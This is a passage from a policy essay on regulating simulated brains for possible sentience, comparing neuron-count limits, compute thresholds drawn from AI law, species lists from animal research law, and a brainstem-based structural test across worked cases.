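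The remaining option is to judge the model by what it does. Linssen and Koene propose standard tests that would compare an emulated person with the original across many skills, mainly to measure how good the copy is. A regulator could instead test for the signs that researchers look for in living animals, such as accepting some heat to get food. The same tests would work for pruned, merged, diluted and mixed models, without anyone having to decide which species a model belonged to.

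Function is the best of these criteria in principle, because it is closest to the reason for concern, but it is the hardest to apply in time. Testing a model for pain means running it and trying to cause pain. A model without a body could not show most of the signs of pain, and a heavily merged model might show them all without feeling anything.

A regulator could use two of the repairs in sequence. It would first use the model's most protected component to determine whether a laboratory needed permission before the first run, with an exemption for borrowed details smaller than a brain region. Short tests of function, starting with rewards and avoiding harmful stimuli, could then help it decide whether to relax the restriction for a particular model.

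## Compute thresholds: the arithmetic and the record in AI law

A limit on computer operations might avoid the counting problems of pruned and merged models, because the computer still has to do arithmetic however builders combine or divide the neurons, and someone can estimate how much. AI law already uses such limits, called compute thresholds. In the European Union, developers have extra safety duties if training a general-purpose AI model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A rough estimate of how many operations a simulated brain needs would help show whether such a limit would suit brain emulation.

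### What a simulated brain costs to run

For most models, a short formula gives the number of operations per simulated second:

operations per second ≈ (synapses × firing rate × operations per spike) + (neurons × updates per second × operations per update)

The firing rate is the average number of spikes a neuron emits per second, and so also how often a typical synapse has to transmit one. Operations per spike is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs at one synapse when a spike arrives. Updates per second is how often the program recalculates each neuron's voltage, and operations per update is the number of arithmetic operations in each recalculation.

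Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond to simulate. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that each neuron updates 1,000 times per second, with 10 operations per update, and spikes once per second, with 10 operations per spike at each synapse. The human figure uses the count of 170 trillion synapses from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post that works through the survey's data.

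| Brain | Synapse part | Neuron part | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 5 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| Mouse | 2.2 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹² |
| Human | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

At this level of detail, a phone could emulate the fly's brain. In the two mammals, the synapses require more compute than the neurons because each neuron has thousands of them.

The firing rate is the hardest term to know in advance, because it depends on what the brain is doing. Neurons in the cortex average between one and five spikes per second, according to the forum post. At five, the human total rises to about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Neurons fire far more than usual during a generalised epileptic seizure, which would raise the total further, yet people usually lose consciousness during such seizures. The same brain can therefore perform more operations per second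 while experiencing less.

### The same neurons in more detail

The survey's data files also cover a more detailed model. Each neuron has five compartments, each with equations for its ion channels. The program updates each neuron 10,000 times a second, using about 345 operations per update. Each synapse temporarily weakens or strengthens with recent use, and updating it takes 8 operations. If the program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived, each synapse requires 80,000 operations per second.

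Most of those updates are unnecessary. Between spikes, a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can wait for the next spike and work out the current value then, in about 100 operations. This method is called event-driven simulation.

| Brain | Simple model (FLOP/s) | Detailed model, event-driven synapses | Detailed model, every synapse updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
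| Fruit fly | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| Mouse | 2.9 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Human | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The neuron and synapse counts are the same across each row, but the compute required rises by a factor of 2,000 to 6,000. The most detailed fly emulation needs more compute than the simplest mouse emulation, and the most detailed mouse emulation needs more than the simplest human one. A limit of 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s would forbid a detailed fly emulation and allow a simple mouse emulation.

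The last two columns describe the same model, with the same neurons firing at essentially the same moments. Better programming alone cuts the compute needed for the human version by a factor of 44. The same difference in programming may also explain why the survey's two figures for a mouse differ at least fiftyfold, since the full report contains estimates for both methods. The forum post's appendix, which supplies the 100 operations per spike, is mostly AI-written, but its human total without event-driven synapses is close to the roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give in the web edition.

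The number of operations also depends on numerical accuracy. The Izhikevich neuron model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond if the programmer accepts rough results, and hundreds or thousands with smaller time steps. A single exponential function can count as either 10 or 20 operations, depending on which shortcut the chip uses.

Real runs follow the same pattern. The detailed mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had 9 million neurons (rounded up to about 10 million on the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* page) and ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. CerebroSim had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons but sustained only 3.3 times that rate.

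### Published estimates for the human brain

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible. These levels correspond roughly to a network of spiking neurons (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), a model of the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches (10²²), and a model that adds the chemistry inside cells (10²⁵).

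Joe Carlsmith reached a much lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. One of his methods resembles the first half of the formula above. It multiplies the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second by 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

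Carlsmith estimated how much computation could match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which needn't copy the brain. His estimate is therefore not a minimum for emulation, and running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s doesn't by itself give a machine a human mind.

The table shows how long a human brain model, running at the speed of a living brain, would take to reach the number of operations set by the EU's AI threshold.

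| Estimate | FLOP/s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, matching the brain at tasks | 10¹⁵ | 317 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 116 days |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, web edition | about 10¹⁹ | 12 days |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 17 minutes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 1 second |

Nobody yet knows which row describes the least detailed model that would work as a person's brain does. Until then, a legislator setting an operations limit for human emulations would be choosing from a range of one second to three centuries.

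### How far CerebroSim falls below the EU line

CerebroSim has 8,600 times as many neurons as the example size rule allows. Feng and colleagues report a sustained rate of 24.44 petaFLOP/s and a computation time of about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes. This report multiplies the two to get roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimate leaves out time spent on setup and waiting for messages between processors, but it should be the right order of magnitude.

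That total is about 1/140,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. LineShine would have to run CerebroSim at the same rate for 13 years to reach it. A single A100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). That is nearly three times CerebroSim's total. Heim and Koessler assume that 10²⁵ operations of AI training cost about $7 million, and at that price CerebroSim's total would cost about $50.

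The total is so low partly because memory and communication between processors, rather than arithmetic, hold brain simulations back. CerebroSim used only about 1.1% of its processors' peak capacity. Most of the work is moving small messages between processors and fetching scattered data from memory. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for models the size of a mammal's brain, and processing power has grown much faster than either. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but only 540 times the memory. A limit on operations would therefore restrict the resource that brain modellers are least likely to run short of.

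### Rates, running totals and training compute

FLOP/s measures how fast a computer performs operations, while FLOP measures how many it performs in total. A compute threshold could apply to either, and the choice matters a great deal for emulation.

Suppose a rule forbade brain models that run above 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The most compute-intensive mouse model in the earlier table needs 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run in real time, so the rule would forbid that, but a laboratory could comply by running it at half speed, which needs only 0.9 × 10¹⁶. Every simulated neuron would still receive the same inputs in the same order, and if the virtual body and cage slowed down as well, the mouse could not notice the difference. On a functionalist view, it would feel whatever it would have felt at full speed. Large brain simulations already normally run slower than real time.

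A running total closes this loophole, because halving the speed doubles the time and leaves the total unchanged. It has another advantage over a neuron limit. If a laboratory runs a hundred copies of the same mouse, or one copy for a hundred times as long, a total covering all its runs increases a hundredfold, and any suffering presumably does too.

A limit on total compute allows some emulation before the rule applies. With the most compute-intensive version of the human model, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow eight days of simulated life, and someone could do the emulated person a great deal of harm in that time. With the simple version, an emulated person could live for 80 years without reaching the limit. A lower limit would shorten these periods but wouldn't prevent pain in the first minute.

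AI law uses a third quantity, training compute, which is the total number of operations used to adjust a model's parameters before anyone puts it to use. This makes sense for language models, which get their abilities from training. An emulation would get most of its abilities from the scanned wiring of an animal that learned in the ordinary way, so its training compute might be close to zero. Some emulations will need extensive fitting to recordings, but Zanichelli and colleagues found the compute required too variable to estimate. A threshold on training compute could therefore miss an accurate emulation of a mouse while covering a crude model that needed a lot of fitting.

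### The thresholds in force and the ones that lapsed

The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can change this number. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable let the Commission fine developers for breaches from August 2026.

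American thresholds have been less durable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for large computing clusters. Even LineShine, the machine behind CerebroSim, would have been well below that threshold, with a theoretical peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The outgoing Biden administration had also used 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. California put 10²⁶ into a state law, SB 53, that September.

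These rules were not written for brain emulations and would seldom apply to them. The EU's threshold covers only general-purpose AI models, which must be able to perform a wide range of tasks, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. An emulated mouse in a neuroscience laboratory would fall outside the threshold on both grounds.

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Developers can calculate it at little expense, and can estimate it before training starts because they plan large runs carefully. Whoever owns the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also spares small companies, since only rich ones can afford to cross it. Developers can't easily evade the rule, because a model trained with less compute will usually be less capable and so less dangerous.

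The last reason depends on scaling laws, the regular relationships measured between training compute and a model's errors. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute goes with fewer errors, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with more risk. They accept that each link is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model's capabilities should then determine what its developer has to do. Other fields use similar filters. In the EU, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users have to assess the risks they pose to society, although crossing that threshold does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

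The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, so a fixed threshold soon stops separating capable models from less capable ones. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used can all improve it without adding much to its training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, because a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely. This is a fair defence of the EU's law, which lets developers rebut the presumption. But their reply doesn't answer her point about dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody examines those models more closely.

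As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Chips also get cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, because more companies, including small ones, can then afford to exceed it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed compute thresholds. About 30 public models were above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025. The paper projects the world's total spending on AI compute, estimates the share that will go to training, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶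 FLOP. The data cover only notable models, so the true numbers may be higher, although some of the models counted will never reach the European market.

They also considered a threshold that moves with the field and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit an office with a fixed number of staff. A moving threshold would make no sense for suffering, because whether an emulated mouse can feel pain doesn't depend on whether another laboratory has emulated a monkey.

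Modified models also complicate the count. Under the AI Act's preamble, compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements before release counts towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning typically adds about 1% and many companies may fine-tune the same model. But they cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a compromise in which a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

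Changing an emulation could take even less compute. Weakening one class of synapse, as Minnick and colleagues did in their fly model, takes almost none. Someone could strengthen an emulated mouse's pain signals in the same way, and a rule that ignored modifications below a third of the original compute would not cover the change.

### What carries over to emulation

Two of Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute thresholds apply to large brain simulations about as well as they do to AI. Teams that want weeks on a supercomputer have to estimate in advance how much time they need. The centre that owns the machine can also check how much they used, and neither the estimate nor the check requires anyone to understand the model.

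Both advantages disappear for small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics processor could run an emulation of a fly brain, and a small cluster could run one of a mouse brain, so only human-sized models need the kind of machine whose owner would notice them. A researcher running a fly emulation on a desktop computer doesn't have to ask anyone for computing time. A compute threshold would therefore be worst at finding the emulations that are likely to come first.

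Developers could also evade such a threshold much more easily with an emulation than with an AI model. Switching a human emulation to event-driven synapses cuts its operations to about a fortieth without changing the emulation, whereas training a language model with a fortieth of the compute and the same methods produces a worse model. Merging groups of neurons saves more operations, but it changes the emulation.

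The most important difference is that no scaling law connects compute to sentience. To judge whether thresholds can be extended to a specialised field, Heim and Koessler ask whether scaling laws hold there. They doubt that thresholds suit AI tools that predict protein structure, because there is little evidence on scaling and data quality matters more. Brain emulation does worse on this test, because researchers can measure how well a program predicts a protein's structure but have no comparable measure of sentience.

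Researchers could build part of the chain for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a benchmark that gives a program 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. Researchers could train models of different sizes on this task and plot their errors against compute, as they do for language models, and they might well find a regular curve. But the best predictor could be an ordinary neural network that has learned the statistics of the recordings without reproducing the processes inside the fish, which Zanichelli and colleagues wouldn't call an emulation. There is also no scale of sentience to put at the other end of the chain, so nobody can check whether a model with fewer errors feels more, the way AI researchers can check whether one writes better code.

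A meter records the computation that a particular program uses, which may not be the amount a mind needs. For the detailed human model, the choice between those two methods of updating synapses alone changes the reading by a factor of 44. A defender of compute thresholds could cite Bostrom and Shulman's claim that significant consciousness requires significant computation, but even if they are right, their claim is about the amount a mind needs.

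### Chips that don't count in FLOP

A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a particular format. Many neuromorphic chips perform none, because they use small whole numbers instead. On these chips, a circuit that represents a synapse does nothing until a spike reaches it. Heim and Koessler advise legislators to write "operations" instead of FLOP, so that a law will still apply if the hardware changes. The American order covered "integer or floating-point operations".

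That wording does not specify what counts as one operation. Intel advertised that Hala Point could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second and process 380 trillion synapses per second. The second number is about 50 times smaller. If a chip handles the arrival of a spike in one step, an inspector might count one operation, while a program on an ordinary processor would use 100 for the same task.

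Analogue hardware is even harder to measure against a compute threshold, because its voltages follow the equations physically instead of being calculated. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a small learning network out of vacuum tubes and motor-driven dials. It performed no countable operations, so a modern machine built on the same principle could be any size without reaching a compute threshold.

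Under integrated information theory, an emulation is more likely to be conscious on brain-like chips than on an ordinary computer. Someone who accepts the theory should therefore worry most about brain-like chips, but an operations count is least meaningful for them. A strict FLOP limit would give laboratories a reason to switch to these chips.

### Weather forecasts and other false positives

On ordinary computers, an operations count has the opposite fault and picks up far too much. A weather model, a simulation of airflow over a wing, or a very small part of a language model's training would use exactly as many operations as CerebroSim did if it ran on LineShine at the same rate for 48 minutes. An inspector who saw only the total could not tell any of them from CerebroSim.

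Applying the compute limit only to brain models would exempt weather simulations, but someone would first have to decide which programs are brain models, which would reopen the arguments over statistical wiring, merged neurons and mixed species. Once an inspector had settled those, the operations count would add little to what the neuron count, wiring and behaviour already showed.

Without such a restriction, the limit would have to be impractically low to protect small animals. Simulating one day of the most compute-intensive fly model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a single A100 at peak speed can perform in about 20 minutes. Simulating a day of the simple fly model takes the same chip half a second.

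## Existing laboratory rules, and both rules applied to the same cases

For decades, regulators have set rules for living brains without using neuron counts or amounts of computation. Laws on animal research list groups of species and stages of development. Ethicists who write about neural organoids (lab-grown brain tissue) look for particular structures or kinds of activity.

### Species lists in animal research law

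The European Union's rules for animal experiments, *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), cover only live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. They apply to mammals from the last third of their development before birth, and to fish larvae once they can feed independently. The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* has almost the same scope.

According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, the British government added the common octopus to its list of protected animals in 1993, after considering evidence about its well-developed nervous system and its potential to feel pain. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* then extended protection to all cephalopods. The same regulations moved the start of protection for unborn mammals from halfway to two-thirds of the way through gestation, so some fetuses lost protection.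 A minister can add other invertebrates by order.

Crabs and lobsters are still not on the list, so a British laboratory needs no licence under the 1986 Act to experiment on them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) explains that Parliament recognised them as sentient in a separate Act of 2022, which set up a committee to review how government policy affects animal welfare.

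The lists don't follow neuron counts. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* notes that laboratories commonly treat zebrafish larvae as protected from the fifth day after fertilisation. A larva of about that age has around 100,000 neurons. A honeybee has nearly ten times as many, but neither law covers it.

The lists are based on more than the capacity for pain. The preamble to the European Union's directive cites evidence that cephalopods can feel pain as the reason for including them. Its reasons for the stricter limits on research with monkeys and apes are their genetic closeness to humans, their social skills and strong public concern.

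Both laws apply only to living animals, so neither covers an emulation. The EU requires researchers to use an alternative to live animals when its legislation recognises one. If an accurate mouse emulation gained that recognition, the requirement would lead laboratories to experiment on the emulation instead of the mouse. That would be good for mice, but the emulation would have no legal protection even if it could suffer.

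### Comparing organoids with fetuses

A mouse's behaviour can show that it is in pain, but an isolated organoid has no behaviour to observe. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral limits of brain organoid research*, therefore suggested comparing its structure with that of a human fetal brain. They cite estimates that consciousness begins at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and pain at about 30, but they think the uncertainty is too great to rule out an onset as early as 20 weeks.

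Only the ordinary rules for human tissue would apply to an organoid less developed than a 20-week fetus's brain. Past that point, researchers would have to show that the expected benefits justified the possible harm and that they could not use unconscious material instead. They would also have to use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the experiment required. If an organoid could interact with its surroundings, they would have to screen it for more advanced mental abilities.

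This proposal bases its limit on maturity, so a tiny organoid could exceed it and a large one might not. Koplin and Savulescu regard it as a coarse stopgap. In principle they would prefer a test of function, such as measuring the complexity of the organoid's electrical response to a magnetic pulse.

Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, objected that nobody knows when a fetus begins to feel, partly because experiments that might settle it would be unethical. Other researchers had suggested treating fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the tissue beneath the developing cortex. Birch and Browning argue that researchers should look for signs of sentience in organoids directly, rather than simply replace 20 weeks with 12. Researchers would then find the smallest organoid that shows these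 signs and use the answer to improve policy on fetuses. Under this approach, regulators could not assume a minimum size before researchers had found one.

Fetal age is even less useful for software. An emulation copied from an adult mouse never had a fetal stage, and a network with 86 billion randomly connected neurons doesn't resemble a human brain at any age.

### The brainstem rule

Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, proposes a more definite test. Under this test, people should treat an organoid as a sentience candidate, however small it is, if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count.

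He starts from five views about what sentience requires, all of which he thinks the evidence leaves open. From the narrowest to the broadest, they are:

- brain mechanisms that only primates have
- the neocortex, the form of cortex that only mammals have
- the neocortex or an equivalent, such as the pallium in birds
- certain midbrain mechanisms, which all vertebrates have
- those midbrain mechanisms or an equivalent, such as the central complex in insects

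People with any of these views can agree that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. This is why doctors may take organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. Researchers disagree only about whether the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produces feeling itself or just keeps the cortex running.

The agreement is about what happens when a brainstem is missing, so it doesn't imply that adding one makes a small piece of tissue a sentience candidate. That claim depends on midbrain views such as Merker's, which many researchers reject. Birch accepts this but holds that one credible view is enough to justify precautions. He doesn't claim that a system without a brainstem is safe, since other theories may give grounds for concern.

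The example species rule protects only mammals, which makes sense if sentience requires a neocortex. If any of the three broader views among his five is right, the rule leaves out animals that can feel.

Electrical activity might provide another test. Birch describes a 2019 experiment in which Trujillo and colleagues trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from recordings of their brain activity. The program then estimated the age of organoids more than 25 weeks old better than chance. Birch calls this a wake-up call, but warns that the program was built to use whatever similarities existed. The organoids consisted only of cortical tissue and had no blood supply. The same caution applies to lifelike rhythms in brain simulations.

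If a type of organoid passes his test, Birch suggests either a ban on that type or a licensing system like the one for animal experiments. He opposes a general ban on organoid research because organoids could replace many laboratory animals.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded in May 2026 that new legislation would be premature because current organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience. The council made nine recommendations, including that institutions should log every organoid project and that an alliance of regulators, funders and researchers should write guidance identifying features that may indicate developing sentience. Finding any of these features would lead to closer ethical review but would not automatically stop the work. In July the British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported that a meeting had agreed to set up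 the alliance.

### Why these proposals contain no neuron limit

None of these laws or proposals sets a maximum number of neurons. Birch is unpersuaded by the common argument that organoids feel nothing because they are small. Bees have about a million neurons, and some organoids already have a similar number. Researchers hope to grow organoids with about 10 million, the same number as the example size limit. Birch thinks it is more relevant that current organoids are isolated tissue with no brainstem.

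China came closer to a numerical rule. In April 2025 its national committee on science ethics issued what the Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes are the first ethical guidelines specifically for organoids. They restrict the mixing of human and animal cells and recommend several ways to monitor for signs of consciousness. In an English-language commentary, Zhou, Lei and Han note that the guidelines don't yet include quantitative thresholds, such as a maximum proportion of human cells in an animal, and that laboratories may need such thresholds to comply. That proportion would not measure the size of the tissue.

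### Seven test cases

A structural rule for software that closely follows Birch's test would forbid running a model that included a working brainstem, or something that did the same job, and so went through cycles of sleep and waking. Birch would also accept a licence, but treating the rule as a ban makes it easier to compare with the two example rules.

The table applies all three to the same cases. The chimera, described earlier, combines a reduced mouse brain, including the brainstem, with a module of human cortex. The broad reading of the species rule covers any model that uses mammal data, while the narrow reading covers only those that could behave like the animal.

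| Case | Simulated neurons | Size rule | Species rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful fruit fly emulation | about 140,000 | allows | allows | forbids, if an insect equivalent counts |
| Faithful larval zebrafish emulation | about 100,000 | allows | allows | forbids |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | about 9 million | allows | forbids only if broad | allows |
| Mouse emulation without a cerebellum | 18 to 29 million | forbids | forbids | forbids |
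| Human-mouse chimera | 10 million | allows | forbids only if broad | forbids |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | forbids | forbids only if broad | allows |
| Large language model | none | allows | allows | allows |

The zebrafish larva has a brainstem, which a faithful emulation would reproduce. Under either example rule, a researcher would not need permission to do things to the emulation that would require a licence if done to the living larva.

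The fly is a less clear case because insects have no brainstem in the vertebrate sense. They do sleep and wake, so a faithful emulation would too. Their circuits may count as the equivalent of a brainstem, depending on whether one accepts the broadest of the five views, which Barron and Klein defend. Today's fly models would pass the structural rule because their neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them.

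The structural rule allows both the Fugaku model, which covers only the cortex, and CerebroSim, whose random local wiring makes a working brainstem unlikely. The size rule distinguishes them only by neuron count.

Adding a timer that raised and lowered input to the whole cortex, to imitate waking and sleep, could complicate the Fugaku case. Birch specifically warns about artificial systems that regulate cortical tissue as a brainstem would. If a timer counted as such a system, the structural rule would also forbid a classroom model of sleep with a thousand neurons, because the rule sets no minimum size.

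A timer shouldn't count under the midbrain views, because it doesn't combine information about the body or its needs. Sleep cycles are only an outward sign that a system that combines this information is working. Someone who thinks the brainstem only keeps the cortex running could reply that a detailed cortex might need nothing more than a timer.

All three rules forbid the mouse without a cerebellum, though its makers could try to escape the species rule by pointing out that it has far fewer than the 90% of neurons that the field expects of a whole-brain emulation. That would be a bad excuse, because people born without a cerebellum are conscious.

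The structural rule applies to the chimera because it has the mouse's brainstem, so nobody has to decide the chimera's species. Its lack of a body would not rule out pain. Birch points out that people can feel phantom pain with no physical stimulus, so a brain model might activate its pain pathways without any bodily input.

Identifying a chimera does not settle how to treat it. Birch and Browning observe that with living chimeras, the hard part is usually working out what the animal needs, because its sentience is not in doubt. A cage that interests an ordinary rat might be agonisingly boring for one with enhanced abilities, and researchers have no population of similar animals to learn from. Similarly, a laboratory that gave a simulated chimera everything a mouse needs could still fail to meet the chimera's own needs.

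A large language model passes the size rule if the rule counts only simulated biological neurons. If the rule counted artificial units, the result would depend on the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 4.7 million units in the hidden layers where programmers usually count "neurons", so it would pass. But it also had 175 billion adjustable connections, not far below the number of synapses in a mouse's brain, so a limit on connections might forbid it. The fact that a language model passes the structural rule isn't evidence that it feels nothing, because Birch's test describes one way to be a sentience candidate and doesn't rule out others.

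### Counting the mistakes

Which rule makes the fewest mistakes depends on which view of sentience is correct. The next table shows how many mistakes each rule makes across the seven cases under three of Birch's five views, assuming that software can feel. The other two views are harder to apply because nobody can say with confidence whether a fish's forebrain is equivalent to a neocortex, or whether the chimera's human module would contain mechanisms that only primates have.

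| Sentience requires | Cases a rule should forbid | Size rule | Species rule, narrow | Species rule, broad | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neocortex | mouse without cerebellum, chimera | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A vertebrate midbrain | the same two and the zebrafish | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A midbrain or an insect equivalent | the same three and the fly | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The structural rule is based on much the same view of sentience as the last row, so its perfect score there is no evidence in its favour. The top row is a fairer test. If only animals with a neocortex can feel, the structural rule needlessly forbids the fly and the fish. The size rule is also wrong in two cases, but in one of them it allows the chimera, which might suffer. The size rule never does better than any of the alternatives.

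The structural rule is harder to enforce, though. An inspector could tell from a model's design whether it includes a brainstem, unless the builders have merged that region into something unrecognisable. To confirm that the brainstem works, the inspector would have to run the model. If it ran 100 times slower than real time, one simulated day would take 100 days, and any suffering could begin long before the test ended. A regulator could avoid the need for this test by presuming that a brainstem works unless the builders have good evidence that it doesn't.

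### Combining size, species and structure

A size limit does less harm if exceeding it only triggers a review, much as compute serves as a first filter in AI law. CerebroSim's team could explain that the wiring is mostly random and the model has no body, and then go ahead. But a limit of 10 million neurons would still exempt the fly, the fish and the chimera from review.

Because a review is less of a burden than a ban, the regulator could lower the trigger to, say, 50,000 neurons. That would cover all three, and many student projects too. An easier first step would be to log each model with a short description, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends for organoids, so that reviewers could pick out the few that needed attention.

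If the species rule had a minimum size of 1 million neurons, the broad reading would no longer forbid small student models based on mouse data, but it would still forbid the chimera. It would also forbid the Fugaku model and CerebroSim, for which a ban seems unnecessary. Extending the rule to all vertebrates, which animal research law covers, would still leave out the larval zebrafish, because its 100,000 neurons are below the minimum.

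The floor could instead be a percentage of the neurons in the animal's brain. At 10%, the rule would cover any larval zebrafish model with more than about 10,000 neurons. But a mouse's brainstem holds only about 5 to 7% of its neurons, depending on which estimate of the total is right. A laboratory could simulate the mouse brainstem alone without falling under the rule, even though on Merker's view the brainstem may be the part that matters most.

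A regulator could also combine size with structure. A rule forbidding only models that have both more than 10 million neurons and a working brainstem would no longer forbid CerebroSim, but it would still allow the fly, the fish and the chimera. A rule forbidding models that meet either condition would forbid all four.

Applying the two tests in order would be better. Anyone planning a run above 50,000 neurons would have to describe the model's structure, and only those whose models had a brainstem or an equivalent would need permission. The fly, the fish, the chimera and the mouse without a cerebellum would go to reviewers, while the other biological models could proceed after a brief check. Each merged unit would count as the number of neurons it replaced.

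The threshold of 50,000 has no scientific basis. Birch's test applies at any size, and some adult insects have far fewer neurons than a fruit fly. The threshold's purpose would be to limit paperwork, and a regulator should be ready to lower it if somebody emulates a smaller animal that shows signs of feeling.

### When a crude rule is better

Defenders of a neuron limit can reply that a crude rule people can check may prevent more suffering than an accurate rule they can't check, because a laboratory would have much less room to dispute a neuron count than to dispute whether a circuit is equivalent to a brainstem, which it could argue about for months.

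Regulators have used crude limits successfully before. British law lets researchers study human embryos for only 14 days. Age has no direct connection to feeling, but a 14-day embryo has no nervous system, so it cannot feel on any of Birch's five views. Birch accepts that researchers could learn a good deal from older embryos, but thinks society should give up that knowledge to avoid even a small risk of creating sentient embryos for experiments.

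Zebrafish larvae are another example. The legal test is whether a larva can feed independently, but laboratories commonly use its age instead. This works because larvae raised in the same conditions develop on much the same schedule. A researcher can't easily change a larva's recorded age without also changing how developed it is.

A limit of 10 million simulated neurons has neither advantage. It isn't cautious enough, since it allows faithful emulations of flies and young fish. Programmers can also change the count without changing what matters, by merging neurons or removing a cerebellum. A limit as cautious as the 14-day rule might be 1,000 neurons, enough for a roundworm. That would stop most research that uses brain simulations, whereas the 14-day rule let the rest of embryology continue.

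The reply is stronger when builders have less freedom. If a funder paid only for emulations copied from one animal's connectome, with nothing removed or merged, an inspector could use the neuron count to identify the animal fairly well. A crude limit is also reasonable when crossing it only means filling in a form, or when the alternative is no rule. Someone confident that flies and young fish feel nothing could accept a limit of 10 million on those terms. Anyone who takes the broader views seriously would need a lower limit.
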